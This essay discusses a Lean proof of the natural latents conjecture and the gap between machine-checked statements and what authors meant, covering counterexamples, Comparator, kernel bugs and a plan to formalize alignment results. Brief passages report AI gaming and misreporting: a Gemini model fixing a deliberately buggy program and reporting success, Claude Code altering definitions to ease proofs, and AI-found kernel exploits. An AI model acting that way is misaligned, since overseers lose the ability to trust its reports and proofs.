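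One contributor disliked that the theorem adds the three errors together, because a deterministic latent can then satisfy it by having a somewhat higher mediation error in exchange for being easy to recover. The contributor wanted to rule this out by requiring the deterministic latent's mediation error to be no higher than the stochastic latent's, and its other errors to be at most a constant multiple of the stochastic latent's.

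Another reader, who said the mathematics was over their head, posted a reply from Claude Opus 5 that contained a counterexample. It uses the same two bits as before. Let the stochastic latent reveal X with probability 1% and otherwise be blank:

- Its mediation error is 99% of 0.531, or about 0.526.
- Y adds nothing about it for someone who knows X.
- X adds 1% of 0.469, or about 0.005, for someone who knows Y.

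The constant latent is excluded because its mediation error is 0.531, just over the limit of 0.526. By the argument about the ring, the remaining errors are at least 0.469 for every other function of X and Y, which is 100 times the stochastic latent's 0.005. If the stochastic latent reveals X only once in a million times, the ratio is a million, so no constant bounds the ratio.

The stochastic latent's total error is only slightly lower than the constant's, at about 0.530 against 0.531. A stochastic latent can use a coin toss to move a small part of the way from the constant to the copy, while a deterministic one must be one or the other. An exact limit on the mediation error rules out the constant, which leaves the copy as the only deterministic option.

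The contributor agreed that this version was false and began work on a weaker one. The counterexample doesn't rule out a version in which the deterministic latent may exceed the limit by a fixed amount, or one in which the mediation error may grow by some constant factor.

### A proof that explained nothing

Lorell didn't write out the 1,771 proof in ordinary mathematical prose, joking that it was too ugly, and didn't try to explain where the number came from. One reader asked why such a simple statement had no common-sense proof, and suggested that a missing theory might make the proof short, or that the conjecture itself might be unnatural and provable only by unnatural methods. Lorell said he had no idea. He hadn't gone through the details very carefully, which he called both a drawback and a selling point of using Lean, and he hoped a simpler proof would provide some insight.

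The first Lean proof produced very little by Thurston's standard, which holds that the product of mathematics is human understanding. The failed 2025 proof had done more, since it gave an attractive picture of how a latent's values merge until only the deterministic part is left, but that picture rested on a false theorem. The Lean proof offers no replacement for it, and Lorell still wanted a constructive proof that would show how to find the deterministic latent.

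This is why people cared about lowering the constant, even though any finite value settles the conjecture. Someone asked whether 500 would be materially different from 1,771, and was told that a bound near the true value would probably reveal more about the structure of the problem. If C is about 2, a proof that gets only to 500 must be very loose somewhere, and is unlikely to depend on whatever makes the statement true. The person who had given up on Claude Fable promised to spend as long as it took to understand a proof with a small constant.

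The contributor who had asked for the stronger version had used a great many tokens on the problem, but didn't think it was particularly important to the wider work on natural abstractions. They wrote that it had been a fun challenge and one of the trickier pieces of formal mathematics to come up in the area.

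## Whether a machine-checked statement says what its author meant

Lorell's file compiled, so the theorem in it is true. A reader pointed out that it might still not be the theorem Lorell meant to prove, which in the reader's experience can happen even with fairly simple proofs. Lean works only on the formal statement, so it can't check whether that statement matches the conjecture in the original blog post.

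### True and useless

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each proof establishes its statement from the definitions and a few standard axioms. An author who doesn't have a proof yet can write `sorry` in its place, and the file still compiles, with a warning.

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean-style notation:

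```
def IsPrime (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  2 ≤ n ∧ ∀ a b, a * b = n → a = 1 ∨ b = 1

theorem goldbach (n : Nat) (big : 2 < n) (even : n % 2 = 0) :
  ∃ p q, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime q ∧ p + q = n := sorry
```

Here ∀ means "for all", ∃ "there exists", ∧ "and", and ∨ "or". A number is prime by this definition if it is at least 2 and, whenever two numbers multiply to give it, one of them is 1.

If someone types ∃ in place of ∀ in the definition, a number needs only some *a* and *b* that fit the rest of the line, and *a* = 1 always does. Every number from 2 upwards then counts as "prime", and the theorem, though its text hasn't changed, follows from n = 2 + (n − 2).

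An extra assumption can also make a theorem differ from what its author meant. If the definition is correct but the theorem has the added condition `(h : IsPrime (n - 3))`, the proof is n = 3 + (n − 3). The theorem is true, but it covers only even numbers that are 3 more than a prime, which excludes 12.

Real mistakes are often harder to spot, because Lean has its own conventions. For example, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found that this convention had changed the meaning of several problems in published test sets. It also found a mistranslated statement whose assumptions contradicted each other, so the statement applied to no object.

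Mistakes that make a statement too strong tend to come to light because nobody can prove the resulting statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (on the number line, a closed and bounded one) reaches a maximum. If the formalizer forgets to say that the set isn't empty, the statement is false and every attempt at a proof will fail. But if the formalizer swaps two phrases, so that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high, the statement is trivially true, since both can be the same point. Mistakes of this second kind make the statement easier to prove, so a search for something that compiles will tend to find them.

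There is some evidence that a statement can pass a machine check without saying what its author meant. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an AI agent translated 227 mathematical statements into Lean, using the compiler's error messages to repair its work. Of the translations, 198 compiled but only 131 kept the intended meaning, a gap of 29.5 percentage points. Some repairs had produced valid Lean that no longer stated the theorem. The gap fell to 11 points when Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, directed the agent, so its size depends heavily on the model.

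### Two versions of the natural latents conjecture

There is unusually good evidence that the formal statement of Lorell's theorem says what he meant. Before he published his post, one of the commenters had independently formalized the same conjecture without AI help. The commenter then proved their own version from Lorell's files, adding a little code to connect the two sets of definitions, and ran the result through a tool called Comparator.

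Lean's *Comparator* takes two files. The challenge file comes from someone the user trusts and states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The solution file can come from anyone and gives the same theorem with a real proof. Comparator checks that the statement, and every definition it relies on, is the same in both files. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts it. If the challenge file had the correct Goldbach statement, Comparator would reject a solution with either the altered definition or the extra assumption.

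With this arrangement, the commenter didn't have to trust any AI output. If the models had weakened Lorell's statement, the connecting code should have been impossible to write, unless the commenter had happened to weaken it in a similar way. The check can't rule out a misunderstanding that both people shared, but that is much less likely than a mistake in one file.

Other readers relied on weaker checks. One asked two AI models to look for exploits and compare the Lean statement with the theorem. The models found nothing wrong, and the reader joked that they might all be conspiring. Someone replied that the models could miss a problem without conspiring, because a model that reads AI-written text may fall into the same frame of mind as the model that wrote it.

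The formal statement is about the total error, while the one in the bounty is about the largest error, but a result for the total is easy to convert into one for the largest. The total is between one and three times the largest error, so a factor of 1,771 for totals gives a factor of at most 5,313 for the largest error.

People can also announce a result before they have updated all the files. When a contributor reported the lower bound of 698, Claude Opus 5 checked the code and confirmed the proof, but noted that two of the theorems intended for others to use still used 1,771.

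### Weak when strong was intended

The contributor who extended the theorem to any number of variables wrote in a comment that they had read the formal definitions and statements and were happy with them. At the end of the comment, they admitted with embarrassment that the proof gave a bound for weak natural latents, which one can work out from all but one of the observed variables. They had meant strong natural latents, which one can work out from any single variable.

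The weak and strong definitions differ only when there are at least three variables, because leaving out one of two leaves just one. Suppose a home win and a sending-off in a football match are independent, each with probability 1/2. One newspaper reports whether the home side won, another reports whether anyone was sent off, and a third reports only whether the answers to those two questions are the same. Any two newspapers reveal both facts, but one alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The pair of facts explains everything the newspapers have in common, so it is a perfect weak natural latent but not a strong one.

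Lean had checked every step, and the theorem was true. The mistake was in generalizing a definition, at the point where two ideas that had always coincided began to differ. Reading the definitions had not exposed it, but a small test case like the three newspapers probably would have. The contributor later proved bounds for strong latents and for every kind between weak and strong.

### How much easier a statement is to check

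Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues for accepting the remaining risk that a formal statement doesn't match what its author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Its proof is hundreds of pages long, and most mathematicians could not check it line by line. With a Lean proof, a person has to check only that one short formal sentence matches the English one. This saves a great deal of checking, since Anthropic's formalization runs to 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Miranda admits that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof, but argues that checking a translation is still far easier than checking an argument.

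This seems right for Fermat, where the statement needs only whole numbers and powers. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on conjectures about integer sequences, also describes the risk of a wrong translation as relatively low for such statements, in contrast to those that rest on long chains of definitions. The natural latents theorem falls somewhere in between, since a reader must also check the definitions of entropy, mutual information and the errors built from them. A theorem about AIXI would also need definitions of a universal machine and a sum over programs.

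It is also easier to trust the formal statement of a famous problem, because many people have scrutinized it. Timothy Chow contrasted well-known conjectures with the ordinary lemmas in a new paper, in a discussion that Rute (2025) started among Lean users with *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*. He thought it very hard for an average referee to make sure that the Lean version of such a lemma matches the one in the paper, even if the author is honest and helpful. Most results in agent foundations are closer to these ordinary lemmas than to well-known conjectures.

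Several proof engineers argued on LessWrong that people put too much faith in formal code. They said it is very common to define a concept in a way that accidentally makes the proof trivial. For example, a proof that translating a program from Python to Lean preserves its meaning is of little use if it assumes that the program always finishes. They had also asked an early version of Gemini to write tests for a sorting program that contained a deliberate mistake. Gemini corrected the program, tested the corrected version and reported success. They concluded that AI models, which already lie, will also prove falsehoods.

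These are good reasons not to let the same model write both the statement and the proof. They don't count much against Miranda's argument, which already assumes that a person checks the statement. One of the engineers' readers described a sensible compromise of writing the main statements with as little AI help as possible. Any mistakes would then be the reader's own, and hopefully random, rather than ones a model had introduced because they made its task easier.

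### Bugs in the checker

The kernel can also be wrong. In 2026 people found several ways to make it accept a proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows. Lean (2026) released a repair on 22 July for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol, and which didn't affect Comparator. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* recounts that three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a different bug. This one worked even with Comparator, according to Lean, but the developers fixed it within an hour of receiving a report on 28 July. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used internal models to find three more routes to a contradiction. Lean notes that nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted one of the bogus proofs. All three needed deliberately constructed input, Lean says, so an honest author is unlikely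 to stumble on them, but an AI trained to get proofs accepted might look for them. A wrong statement is still the greater risk, because rerunning old proofs through a repaired kernel can expose bogus ones but won't catch a faithfulness error.

### A proposal to formalize alignment theory

People had already formalized a few alignment results in proof assistants, such as Löb's theorem in Agda. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) announced a Lean proof of a theorem related to debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. Irving called the theorem fairly simple and the work a fun exercise.

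In 2026 a mathematician asked for money on Manifund, a website for funding projects, to do this more systematically. The candidates included work by Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, and older MIRI results such as logical induction. For each result, the mathematician would write:

- a short article in ordinary mathematical language, with only the definitions and the theorem or conjecture, and notes on any differences from the source;
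- a Lean file that follows the article closely, with `sorry` for all but trivial proofs, and with "sanity check" lemmas to show that the definitions behave as they should.

AI models would supply most of the proofs, and Comparator would check them against the human-written file. The smallest version of the project would cost $7,000 and last two months, and the largest would cost $30,000 and last six.

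The mathematician had seen Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove, and warned that having Lean somewhere in the process "does not protect you from slop". Another idea was to test how well people can spot deliberately corrupted formalizations. Such a test would be valuable because both Miranda's argument and the proposal depend on people being good at this. The contributor who overlooked the weak latents did so despite reading attentively, and no one was trying to deceive them.

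A similar plan is already in use in economics. In *EconCSLib*, Garg (2026) has language models write Lean code for research papers while people, with some AI help, check that the formal statements match the papers' claims. Publishing any differences between the formal statements and the text is also useful. The Lean files for *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), a paper written largely by AI, come with a list of the places where the two differ in form.

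Sanity checks matter most when some definitions are left as `sorry`, which the proposal allows if other statements in the file determine their meaning. Lean's documentation for Comparator explains how this can go wrong. A challenge might ask for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, with "true" or "false" as the intended answer. Comparator will also accept the Riemann hypothesis itself, since every statement is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore says that someone must always check such answers separately.

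An older objection is that agent foundations researchers have little use for proof assistants. One sceptic didn't expect the tools to help them much with research or teaching, and thought they cared more about understanding a proof than about having a computer certify it. The sceptic imagined an alien sending a gigabyte of code for the proof assistant Coq that supposedly proves the Riemann hypothesis. Running it would provide some evidence, but nobody should feel obliged to believe the result. A friend suggested sending each of a thousand experts a thousand lines to make sense of. The sceptic guessed this would give two or three times as much assurance as trusting the computer alone.

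The natural latents proof partly supports this, since even Lorell had not studied its details. But the sceptic underrated the value of certification to people who have already been wrong once. Certification also gave contributors a starting point for lowering the constant without first having to understand the whole proof.

A more serious difficulty, which the proposal itself admits, is that theoretical AI safety currently lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs. People would like to prove that an AI system is safe, but have no good mathematical definition of "safe". Natural latents were ready to formalize in Lean because Wentworth and Lorell had spent years arriving at a precise conjecture. Most of the frameworks in dispute don't have one yet.

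A Lean file for updateless decision theory (UDT1) would need an entry for M, the mathematical intuition. Lean would compile the file whether the formalizer made M a variable or left its definition as `sorry`. If M were a variable, every theorem would cover all possible versions of it, which is how McAllister understood the theory. Using `sorry` would leave the definition blank until someone discovered the right M, which is closer to Nesov's view.
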